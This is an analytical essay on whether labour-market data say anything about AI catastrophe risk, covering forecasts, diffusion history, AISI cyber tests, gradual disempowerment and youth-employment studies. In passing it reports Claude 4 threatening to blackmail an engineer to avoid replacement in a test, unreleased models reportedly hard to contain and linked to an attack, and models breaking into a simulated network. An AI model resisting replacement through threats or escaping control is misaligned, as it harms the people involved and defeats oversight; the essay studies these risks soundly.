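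But the two groups are not fully independent. People at the same company hear the same internal news and may share the same mistaken assumptions about how fast the technology is moving. In Fortune (2025), two other Anthropic researchers predicted that widespread automation of white-collar work could come within a few years. If many forecasts from people at the company were wrong in the same direction, an outsider could reasonably question the warnings from people there too.

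### What Amodei forecast

Dario Amodei makes both forecasts, so the defence that different people make them does not apply to him. In a June 2026 interview, he put the chance that AI leads to a collapse of civilisation at 10–25%, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language summary, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). His jobs forecast is the obvious one to check.

Amodei's forecast dates from 28 May 2025, when Axios published *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview with him. According to the article, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Axios attributes this sentence to Amodei but does not put it in quotation marks, so the word "could" may be his or the reporters'. He sounds surer in one quoted remark, where he says most workers are unaware that "this is about to happen". Elsewhere he describes a future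 in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people don't have jobs, which Axios calls "one very possible scenario".

A forecast that something "could" happen cannot fail if taken literally, but press reports have tended to state Amodei's forecast more firmly. By January 2026, when Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers, Fortune (2026) was describing a prediction that the jobs "will be" eliminated. In November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, softened the claim again to "some" entry-level jobs. A sceptic who wants to test Amodei's forecast should first establish its exact wording.

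The two halves of the forecast are also hard to reconcile. In *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), the US think tank ITIF puts entry-level white-collar jobs at less than 15% of the labour force. Halving them would put at most 7.5% of the labour force out of work. Even if none of those people found other jobs, unemployment would rise from about 4% to between 11% and 12%. So unemployment would reach the lower end of Amodei's range only if most of the displaced workers stayed unemployed, and the upper end only if there were heavy job losses among other workers too.

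ITIF's use of the figures is too comforting. ITIF calculates that the forecast implies about 2.6 million lost jobs a year, and compares this with the roughly 20 million US workers whom employers lay off or fire in a normal year. But most of those 20 million workers move into other jobs that already exist or soon will, while Amodei was talking about jobs that disappear for good.

The deadline has also been moving. Five years from the original interview is May 2030, but Amodei repeated the one-to-five-year window in his January 2026 essay and again in the June interview, which would extend it to June 2031. A forecaster who keeps restating the same window never reaches its deadline, so a fair test uses the earliest date and counts any later one as a new forecast.

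Amodei's expectations have also shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in Fortune. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, the remaining 10% might expand to fill people's working day and make them about ten times as productive. A month later he was again warning of lasting losses, which he said might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

By early December 2026, the forecast was 18 months old and unemployment was 4.0%. About six months had passed of the 48-month window in which Amodei's forecast could come true. Someone who had initially given it a 50% chance, and thought the jump in unemployment equally likely to come at any point in the window, should have lowered that estimate to about 47%, because an eighth of the window had passed without the jump.

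This is a little generous to Amodei, because a change on that scale should show up in particular occupations before it reaches the national rate. McCrory looked for such signs in July but found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate, though hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened. Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the size and timing of the original forecast. That seems right for the early part of the forecast period but premature for the rest. Axios described employers seeing the savings "almost overnight" and then all acting at once. If that is right, the figures would look ordinary until shortly before unemployment jumped.

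Amodei's forecasts of job losses may also fail because people heed them, which is another reason for caution in scoring him. Fortune reported in June 2026 that he says he gives these warnings so that governments and firms have the best chance to adapt, and not because he is "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'". So far he could not use this as an excuse, because *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters may respond to AI, reviewed US bills in May 2026 and found none that dealt with displacement on the scale he describes.

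### The GPT-2 dinner

If the forecast fails in 2030, the date will have been wrong, but the reasons behind it might still be right. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an example from his past in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025).

In 2019 OpenAI hosted a dinner in San Francisco for researchers to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model it had just created. Carlini attended for Google and went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was basically correct, because GPT-2 did no damage, but he says he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was so incompetent. The guests who thought that similar tools could do harm later had the better argument, and he had not answered it.

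Everyone at the dinner could have agreed that GPT-2 would be harmless, but they would still have disagreed about its successors. The years in which GPT-2 did no harm didn't help settle that disagreement, because both sides expected GPT-2 to be harmless. Later models provided better evidence. In his 2025 essay, Carlini took it as obvious that a model able to find unknown flaws in an operating system would be dangerous. According to 虎嗅网's summary, Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser by June 2026, and Anthropic was delaying the model's release because defences were not ready.

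This is one man's memory of a dinner, which he wrote down in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. The argument holds without his account, but if believers can always reply that the date was wrong and the mechanism is right, no evidence could ever count against the mechanism. A believer who gives this reply should lower her confidence in the mechanism a little each time a predicted date passes, and say what the mechanism implies for the next few years.

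A failed jobs forecast may reflect poorly on a person's economics and hardly at all on their view of AI. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the effect on employment depends on how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, whether it replaces workers or assists them, how many new tasks it creates, and how easily people change occupations. Suppose a forecaster is right about how many tasks AI will be able to do, and has an independent 70% chance of being right about each of the other four factors. They will be right about all four only 24% of the time, so their jobs forecast will usually fail even though they understood the technology. An extinction warning also depends on the judgement about capability, but not on how easily people change occupations.

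Forecasts of AI capability have a better record than forecasts about jobs. Krishnan, who calls the existential threat fanciful, says that AI kept improving "at a blistering pace" and can now write code autonomously. Extrapolation has sometimes underestimated progress, as when Claude Fable 5.2 scored about seven points above Epoch AI's trend in November 2026. Other predictions are hard to score. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", and people will disagree about whether they did. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 economic policy framework that it cannot forecast capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead, though some of its staff sound more confident.

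A forecaster who had all this in mind would have given the jobs forecast a low probability. If he presented it as nearly certain, its failure shows that he is overconfident, and his 20% estimate of the chance of extinction should be discounted too.

### El Louadi's test of two extinction forecasts

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis tries to test extinction warnings against what has happened. He examines *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by about 2027, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He says both rely on an argument that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, in which a machine improves itself faster and faster, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal goals. El Louadi looks for each of these steps in the record of 2023–2025, finds none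 of them, and calls for "a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe.

El Louadi does not give the probabilities that such an update needs, and they would differ between the two works. *AI 2027* has a date in its title, so the absence of early signs by November 2025 is some evidence against it. The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional. Nobody had built a superhuman AI by 2025, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected everyone to still be alive. El Louadi also cites the sixty years since Good wrote as evidence, but for most of that time computers were far too weak for the question to arise. Those decades, like the harmless years of GPT-2, therefore have a likelihood ratio of about one.

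Several of his observations were open to challenge when he made them, and 2026 has overtaken others.

He reports that progress shows no inflection point, but the line he draws to show this plots predicted performance. He calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to past models, so the line would be straight whatever happened to models' actual abilities. Epoch AI's index, which uses test results, began to rise more than twice as fast after September 2024, over a year before he wrote.

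His evidence of diminishing returns is that spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, no matter how quickly they improve at everything else.

El Louadi's claims about self-improvement held up better. He wrote that humans had conceived every major advance in how models are built and that no system had kept improving itself without them. By June 2026, Amodei estimated that AI had raised the productivity of AI research and development by 20–30%, and said the figure was growing exponentially. That is a real change from El Louadi's account, in which the models contribute nothing of their own. But AI that helps human researchers is still some way short of Good's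 machine, which redesigns itself unaided. El Louadi's narrower claim that no system had kept improving itself without humans therefore remained true at least until then.

El Louadi also says nobody had observed strategic misalignment, meaning AI that schemes in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Six months before his paper, Axios had described an Anthropic test in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Because the test was artificial, he could fairly leave it out of a record of real events. The agents that attacked real targets in 2026 are harder to leave out, although their attacks were nowhere near lethal.

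In his paper, El Louadi classes labour displacement as an observable risk and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one. As evidence of displacement, he cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk". That figure measures *AI exposure*, an estimate of how far AI could do, or is already doing, the tasks of a job. It does not count people who have lost work. Eight months later, McCrory's data showed little sign of displacement. If El Louadi held mass job loss to the standard he applies to extinction, he would have to call much of it speculative too.

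He concedes that his data cannot rule out a later acceleration, and he asks for "concrete, replicable evidence" of the relevant capabilities and failures before anyone assigns a high probability to near-term catastrophe. Such evidence would be more useful than the unemployment rate because it is closer to what the warnings are about.

### Do sceptics name their own test?

Sceptics regularly ask believers to commit themselves in advance. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, wants them to bet on their views in financial markets. By Bayes' rule, anyone who treats a quiet economy as evidence against the danger must also treat disruption as evidence for it. They should therefore be able to say how much disruption, and by when, would make them more worried.

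Few writers say what economic result would change their position on existential risk. Hanson did not say how large AI's share of the economy should be before the waiting ends. Krishnan accepts that all white-collar jobs may disappear within a decade but does not say whether that would change his view of extinction. El Louadi says what kind of evidence he wants but not how much.

People have set unemployment thresholds for other purposes. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a populist backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, but admits that the number is arbitrary. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) proposes more generous support for workers as unemployment reaches about 10%, and at that level Anthropic would also support government rules to slow displacement. Both thresholds concern political or economic responses, not how dangerous AI would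 then be.

McCrory comes closest to good practice, though his subject is jobs, not extinction. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on his July essay, says he put a 12-month limit on his judgement that AI is not destroying jobs. It also lists two signs that would count against it: unemployment in highly exposed jobs diverging from the rate in other jobs, and a fall in the value of human expertise when people work with AI agents.

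The official could do the same for extinction. He could write that he now gives the claim a 1% chance, and that at the end of 2028 he will check whether unemployment has risen by three percentage points more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. If he thinks that result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, seeing it should raise his estimate from 1% to about 4%. If he thinks job losses on that scale are just as likely with a safe technology as with a dangerous one, his likelihood ratio is one, and he should stop citing the jobs report as evidence about extinction.

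## Whether economic disruption would come before catastrophe

How the official should interpret a jobs report that shows little disruption depends largely on whether he expects disruption to come before catastrophe. Such a report is good news, at least for a while, if AI must put millions of people out of work before it can kill on a large scale, but he can learn little from it if the killing could come first. The two might also be stages of one process, in which people lose their jobs, then their political influence, and finally any say over the future.

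### Disruption first

The clearest case for expecting disruption first comes from Carlini, in the same essay that describes the GPT-2 dinner. He sorts the harms that AI might do by how capable it has to be:

1. Email fraud that an attacker tailors to each victim takes little more than the models of early 2025.
2. Mass surveillance without human watchers takes slightly better ones.
3. Mass unemployment takes models that are quite a bit better.
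4. Extinction, or a biological weapon that one person makes with AI's help, takes models that outdo people at basically every task.

He concludes that extinction is less likely than the lesser harms and would come only after them. A system able to kill everyone would need a good deal of intelligence and the freedom to act unsupervised, since anyone who reviewed its plan would stop it. Such a system could presumably do most office jobs too.

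If extinction can only follow mass unemployment, it cannot be the more probable of the two by any given date. Someone who gives a 5% chance to mass unemployment by 2030 and an 8% chance to extinction by 2030 has to change one of those estimates or give up the assumption that mass unemployment must come first. For mass unemployment, Carlini estimated in March 2025 that US unemployment had at least a 10% chance of passing 10% within five years if nobody intervened.

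Even if economic disruption would come before a catastrophe, a quiet economy rules out a catastrophe only for the length of the gap between them. Suppose mass unemployment would come at least five years before a catastrophe. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, a catastrophe is ruled out only until the end of 2031. An official who waited for mass unemployment before starting to build an inspection body, which takes ten years, could finish it five years after the catastrophe.

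Carlini acknowledges that his argument depends on a slow "takeoff", meaning a fairly long interval between the first generally capable models and models that could threaten everyone. If the interval is only days or weeks, perhaps because a model is rewriting its own code, people will have no time to react to the lesser harms. He thinks this is unlikely. He takes more seriously the possibility that the lesser harms will come first but people will do little about them. Courts might still be deciding liability and legislators debating a basic income when the dangerous models appear.

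Gans also expects other dangers to come first, for a different reason. He was writing after a conference on the economics of transformative AI, where quite a few people thought a superintelligence might well kill everyone to protect its own existence. Gans replies that people would be unlikely to threaten something so profitable. He observes that AI's economic value already keeps people from slowing its development. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to fear people only if it stopped being valuable to them. He thinks the significant risks surely come earlier, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

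Gans's argument is weaker than Carlini's. The value of AI as a whole does not protect any particular model, because developers keep replacing old models with new ones. In the Anthropic test that Axios described, Claude 4 resorted to blackmail to stop an engineer from replacing it. A system could also harm people without fearing them, for example by taking the energy they need, one of the routes to extinction Carlini lists. The earlier danger Gans has in mind is malicious use, so his argument supports watching for AI-assisted attacks more than watching the unemployment rate. Mass unemployment might even undermine his reassurance, since millions of people who had lost their jobs to AI would have a reason to want it switched off.

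### Why the early years could look normal

If disruption comes first, people may not recognise it. In *AI & Jobs*, an essay on labour policy, Leicht argues that those who expect ordinary automation and those who expect mass displacement may both be right, one after the other.

In what might be called the normal phase, AI does some tasks better or more cheaply than people, and people manage the AI and do the remaining tasks. People stay employed because lower prices raise demand and new kinds of work appear. The economist Michael Webb gives the example of cash machines in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*. Cash machines reduced the number of staff in each bank branch but also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened so many more branches that the total number of branch staff rose.

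The displacement phase begins once AI agents are autonomous enough to leave people no tasks in their fields, and general enough that displaced workers have few other fields to move to. People can then keep their jobs only by costing no more than the AI, whose price keeps falling. Suppose a clerk checks 20 contracts a day and an AI service charges $10 a contract. An employer might pay the clerk up to $200 a day. If the AI's price halves every year, the clerk's work is worth at most $50 a day after two years, which is too little to live on in most rich countries.

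Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the phases. He expects training to be slow for work with no clear right answer, machines to have trouble with the physical world, and political backlash to hold firms back. During those years the jobs figures would look healthy, and people who had warned of displacement would seem to have been wrong just as the policies they wanted were becoming most necessary. Healthy figures would be very weak evidence about whether displacement was coming, because they would be expected either way.

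Leicht's view can be tested, even though he predicts, conveniently, that the early evidence will go against him. If agents become as autonomous and general as he describes, and wages and employment are still healthy several years later, he is wrong. He also wants better data for judging this, such as more detailed official statistics and more disclosure from AI companies about how customers use their models to automate work.

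The headline figures might not show even a fairly large change, because firms can automate without dismissing anyone. Webb says the average McDonald's worker leaves after about six months. If McDonald's automated every task, it could stop hiring and have almost no employees within a year. The first sign would be a shortage of openings for young people.

### The switchboard

The argument that catastrophe would come first begins with slow *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from invention to everyday use. Webb's best example is the telephone switchboard, where operators connected calls by hand. By his account, a machine that could do their whole job existed in 1892. The number of operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T, the telephone monopoly, was the largest employer in the United States. The last manual operator jobs disappeared in about 1980.

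Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical call switching even earlier, to the 1880s. They found that AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s, although operators once made up more than half of its workforce. Nearly every other part of its business depended on how operators handled calls, so AT&T first had to adapt the business and the machines to each other.

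Cost was the other obstacle. If automatic equipment cost $100,000 at any exchange and an operator earned $1,000 a year, a city exchange with 200 operators would recover the money in six months, but a village exchange with one operator would take 100 years. Webb says AT&T started with the big cities and left the smallest places until last.

Anyone in 1915 who judged automatic switching by the number of operators would have concluded that the technology was making little progress. Even when the jobs did disappear, the effect on total employment was small. AT&T mechanised more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, but Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found no fall in overall employment among later generations of young women, who went into clerical and service work instead. The women who were already operators suffered most, and ten years later they were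 more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

The switchboard is an extreme case, but other broad technologies also spread slowly. Webb says electricity and computing each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users. Computers and software made up almost none of the US capital stock in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

AI should spread faster than switchboards did because installing it doesn't require new wiring in each village. Carlini points out that once a developer has trained a model to do a job, a firm can run millions of copies. But he also notes that self-driving car companies had worked for about a decade before they offered a commercial service. Growth was then quick, with Waymo's weekly trips rising from 10,000 to 150,000 in the year to November 2024.

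Professional bodies may slow the adoption of AI further. In Webb's research, exposure to AI peaks at around the 88th percentile of pay, among people such as lawyers and accountants. These workers also have the most power to block competition. Webb is confident that such groups will delay AI for a long time however fast it improves, because "you can always pass a bill to say no".

### Abilities that need no customers

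Before a bank can replace its clerks with AI, it has to satisfy its lawyers, regulators and customers and reorganise its work around the new system. These obstacles have little effect on an attacker, who needs a single copy of a model to work only once. A model can also go wrong inside the company that built it, even if it has no customers.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how far such abilities can advance ahead of their economic effects. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had given the network strong security controls and had not planted a way in. It had reported the first success by any model on a much easier network, which was small and weakly defended, only in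 April.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months on the new test and expected it to last much longer. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

The conditions favoured the models because their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The public versions might not do as well against a real company. But the ability exists, and nobody could have inferred it from the jobs report that came out three days later.

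GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the six models that fell short of the standard for an employee in Hong's tests at Epoch AI. Together, these results suggest that AI can acquire some dangerous skills at an expert level while it is still a poor substitute for an office worker, which is some evidence against Carlini's ordering.

One likely reason is that success at hacking is easy to check. Developers can test whether a model got into a network and reward it when it does, over many attempts. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the measures on which AI progress sped up in 2024, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer cannot as easily judge whether a letter to an angry client is tactful. If this is right, the order in which AI acquires skills depends partly on how easily developers can score them, and harmful skills can be easy to score.

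The strongest models may not be on the market. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and people who take their fears to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models, which had not yet gone on sale when it happened.

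Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do, economic data will increasingly reflect the effects of older and weaker systems. Some of the dangers would remain, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged when telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Breaking into a network falls far short of a catastrophe. A biological attack also takes materials, a laboratory and somebody willing to carry it out. To rule without people, an AI system would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, and an economy that had hardly adopted AI would have few robots to do that work. The more physical work a catastrophe requires, the more likely people would be to see the economy change beforehand. The evidence from late 2026 therefore supports the view that catastrophe would come before economic disruption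 most strongly for attacks in which people use AI as a weapon, and much less strongly for a lasting takeover.

### When the workplace is an AI laboratory

A takeover could still come early if AI speeds up its own development. That would require AI to transform the work of only a few laboratories. Suppose it replaced 10,000 researchers and none of them found another job. In a US labour force of about 170 million, unemployment would rise by 0.006 percentage points, far less than the tenth of a point to which the official rate is rounded.

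Google's statements in autumn 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. In an interview on 29 November, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind its growing capabilities.

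The same article cites figures from the October report. AI was writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Even with such figures, research overall may be speeding up only a little, because writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes a fifth of the time on a project, an AI that did it instantly would make the project just 25% faster. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

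Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. AI that helps engineers find bugs fits the article's description, but it is far from the machine I. J. Good had in mind. The situation may also have changed, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Companies also have reason to make their AI sound less capable in a safety report than in an interview.

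The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on an assessment of the whole research process. But it may not hold for long, since the share of code changes written mostly by AI can double in five months. An official who wants to know whether a runaway process has started would do better to ask the laboratories how much of their research AI does than to wait for the next jobs report.

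### Losing work, then losing power

Economic disruption could cause a catastrophe as well as warn of one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this idea *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites them for the claim that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society. People could lose the direct control they exercise by voting and choosing what to buy, and the indirect influence they have because society cannot run without them.

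No machine has to rebel for this to happen. With some help from Leicht and Carlini, the process can be set out in steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper than people at most work, and firms replace them. In Carlini's example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi pays only the company, where a share of the fare used to go to a driver.
2. People who have lost their wages buy less, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
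3. They also lose the power to strike. Leicht counts the ability to withdraw labour as a form of political capital.
4. Governments come to draw most of their taxes from AI companies. They then have weaker reasons to keep everyone else educated, healthy and content.
5. Rulers no longer need many people to carry out their decisions.
6. By the time the public objects, it has little left to bargain with.

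Carlini explains the fifth step with the idea of a "winning coalition", the people a ruler must keep satisfied to stay in power. This is roughly a plurality of the population in a democracy and, by his estimate, often 10–20% in a dictatorship. In a country of 50 million, a 15% coalition is 7.5 million people, but the ruler might need only a few tens of thousands if AI kept the accounts and enforced the law. A human official can also refuse an order or leak it to the press, and Carlini worries that an AI system never would.

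If people never regained their influence, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if nobody died. Power might end up with a small group of owners and rulers, or with nobody in particular if AI systems ran firms and ministries in pursuit of targets that no one had thought through.

There are good objections to this, most obviously that political rights don't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. This is a difficulty for the argument, though pensioners live in societies that still need their children and grandchildren to work. Democracy has not yet been tested in a country that needs hardly any of its citizens to work.

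Another objection is that people would see the change coming and act while they still had the votes. Webb's remark about passing a bill applies here too, and Leicht expects a backlash to slow the spread of AI firms. Parliaments could tax AI companies and give every citizen a share of the profits. That would make up for lost purchasing power, but it would not restore the power to strike or make rulers depend on officials again. A country might also hesitate to restrict AI if its rivals did not. If Leicht is right that the early years will look normal, voters may see no reason to act until their position has weakened.

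The step from lost jobs to lost political power is the least certain part of the argument, at least in established democracies. The point about enforcement is more persuasive for autocracies, where little besides their usefulness protects most people. Carlini says that politics is far outside his field and he cannot speak about it with much confidence.

If gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility, it makes little sense to watch economic disruption first and consider existential risk later, because the disruption would be the early part of the catastrophe. The unemployment rate might also be the wrong thing to watch. Leicht expects political pressure to preserve jobs that are increasingly sinecures. A country could keep unemployment at 4% while most of its workers did nothing their employers needed, so a strike by those workers would achieve nothing. Better measures would be the share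 of national income that goes to wages and the number of people a government needs to keep essential services running.

### What the official would see

The expected order of events also affects how much a quiet year should lower belief in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a quiet 2028 lowered the official's belief in an existential catastrophe from 10% to about 7%, because he gave a quiet year a probability of 0.6 if the danger was real and 0.9 if it was not. He might have reached the 0.6 by giving a weight of 40% to disruption coming first, 40% to catastrophe coming first and 20% to disruption being the route to catastrophe. If the probabilities of a quiet 2028 in those three cases are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the weighted average is 0.6.

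The same quiet year would have lowered his estimate to about 5% if he had been certain that disruption would come first, while he would have ended at 9% if he had been certain that catastrophe would. AISI's results and the attack by unreleased models are reasons to think it somewhat more likely that catastrophe would come first, and so to be less reassured by the jobs report.

| Order of events | What it requires | What economic data would show before the harm |
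|---|---|---|
| Disruption first | AI needs more ability to cause a catastrophe than to replace most workers; takeoff is slow; firms adopt AI before the most dangerous systems arrive | Several years of apparently normal automation, then large job losses and falling wages |
| Catastrophe first | Dangerous skills arrive before general office skills, or AI research accelerates inside a few laboratories; one attacker or one unreleased model can do great harm without wide adoption | Possibly nothing unusual in employment or wages |
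| Disruption as the route | AI replaces most human work; people's political influence depends heavily on their economic role; governments do not protect that influence in time | A falling share of income going to wages, perhaps with low unemployment if people keep jobs that no longer matter |

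## What labour and productivity data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a large study, already offers possible evidence of economic disruption. It reports that employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no comparable fall among older workers in the same occupations.

The three economists used payroll records from ADP, which serves firms employing more than 26 million US workers in total. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task, and split the ranking into fifths.

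Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

This is easy to miss in the totals. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Exposed occupations had employed 57% of the 22–25 age group, so the decline in the group's jobs there took about six percentage points off its total employment. Growth in other jobs offset most of that, leaving the group's employment down only 1.9%. The group also makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the change has little effect on figures for all ages.

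Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, so the change among young workers did not extend to everyone in those occupations. Employers mostly cut back on hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs have also become less likely to leave or lose them, and base pay has hardly diverged.

The decline is also steepest where people use AI to do a task outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automating uses. They found no such decline for uses that assist the worker.

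The gap is still widening, though more slowly than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the current 19%. On the simpler measure now used, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to measure the effect of AI. The best-known rival explanation is interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding, and the easiest way to do that is to stop hiring beginners. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, raised this objection and called the AI explanation flawed.

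Interest rates don't appear to explain the employment gap between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, because the gap barely changes when researchers adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth before that adjustment and 17.8 points after it. The adjustment makes little difference partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, where AI exposure is low. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

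Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap halves to 9. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so the range from 8 or 9 points to 18 is a fairer summary than either end.

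Some of the fall in exposed occupations also simply reversed a pandemic boom. They did unusually well in 2020, partly because people could do them from home. The economists estimate that the relative position of the most exposed jobs has dropped by about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 or so points brought it back to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

ADP's clients may not resemble the rest of the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, small enough to be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes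 in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy. Young people who once would have joined ADP's clients may also be finding work elsewhere.

Layoff announcements are an unreliable measure of the jobs lost to AI. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 and now pays more to borrow has an ordinary reason to cut staff, but it may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Taking such claims at face value overstates the losses. Counting announcements can also understate them, because a firm that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave has nothing to announce.

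Payroll records avoid both errors because they show who is employed, whatever reason the employer gives. They also suggest that, at least for young workers, the gap comes from hiring rather than layoffs, so layoff figures would miss it. There may be exceptions, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

### Evidence from other countries

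A French study published in October 2026, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a Banque de France survey of how firms use AI. The records run from January 2019 to March 2026. They cover more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

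Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21–29 had fallen 28% from their November 2022 level in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and 7.5% in the least exposed. In the exposed occupations, this amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

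The fall in departures offsets much of the effect of lower hiring on employment. Suppose an exposed occupation has 100 young workers, and 20 used to arrive and 20 to leave each year. After the French changes, about 14 would arrive and 15 would leave, so the occupation would shrink by only one worker a year. The French gap of 21 points looks similar to the American 19%, but it measures hires, while the American figure measures the number of people employed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

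Canada is the main counterexample. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for all beginners would explain that better than AI does. The American and French studies differ because less exposed jobs held up much better in their data.

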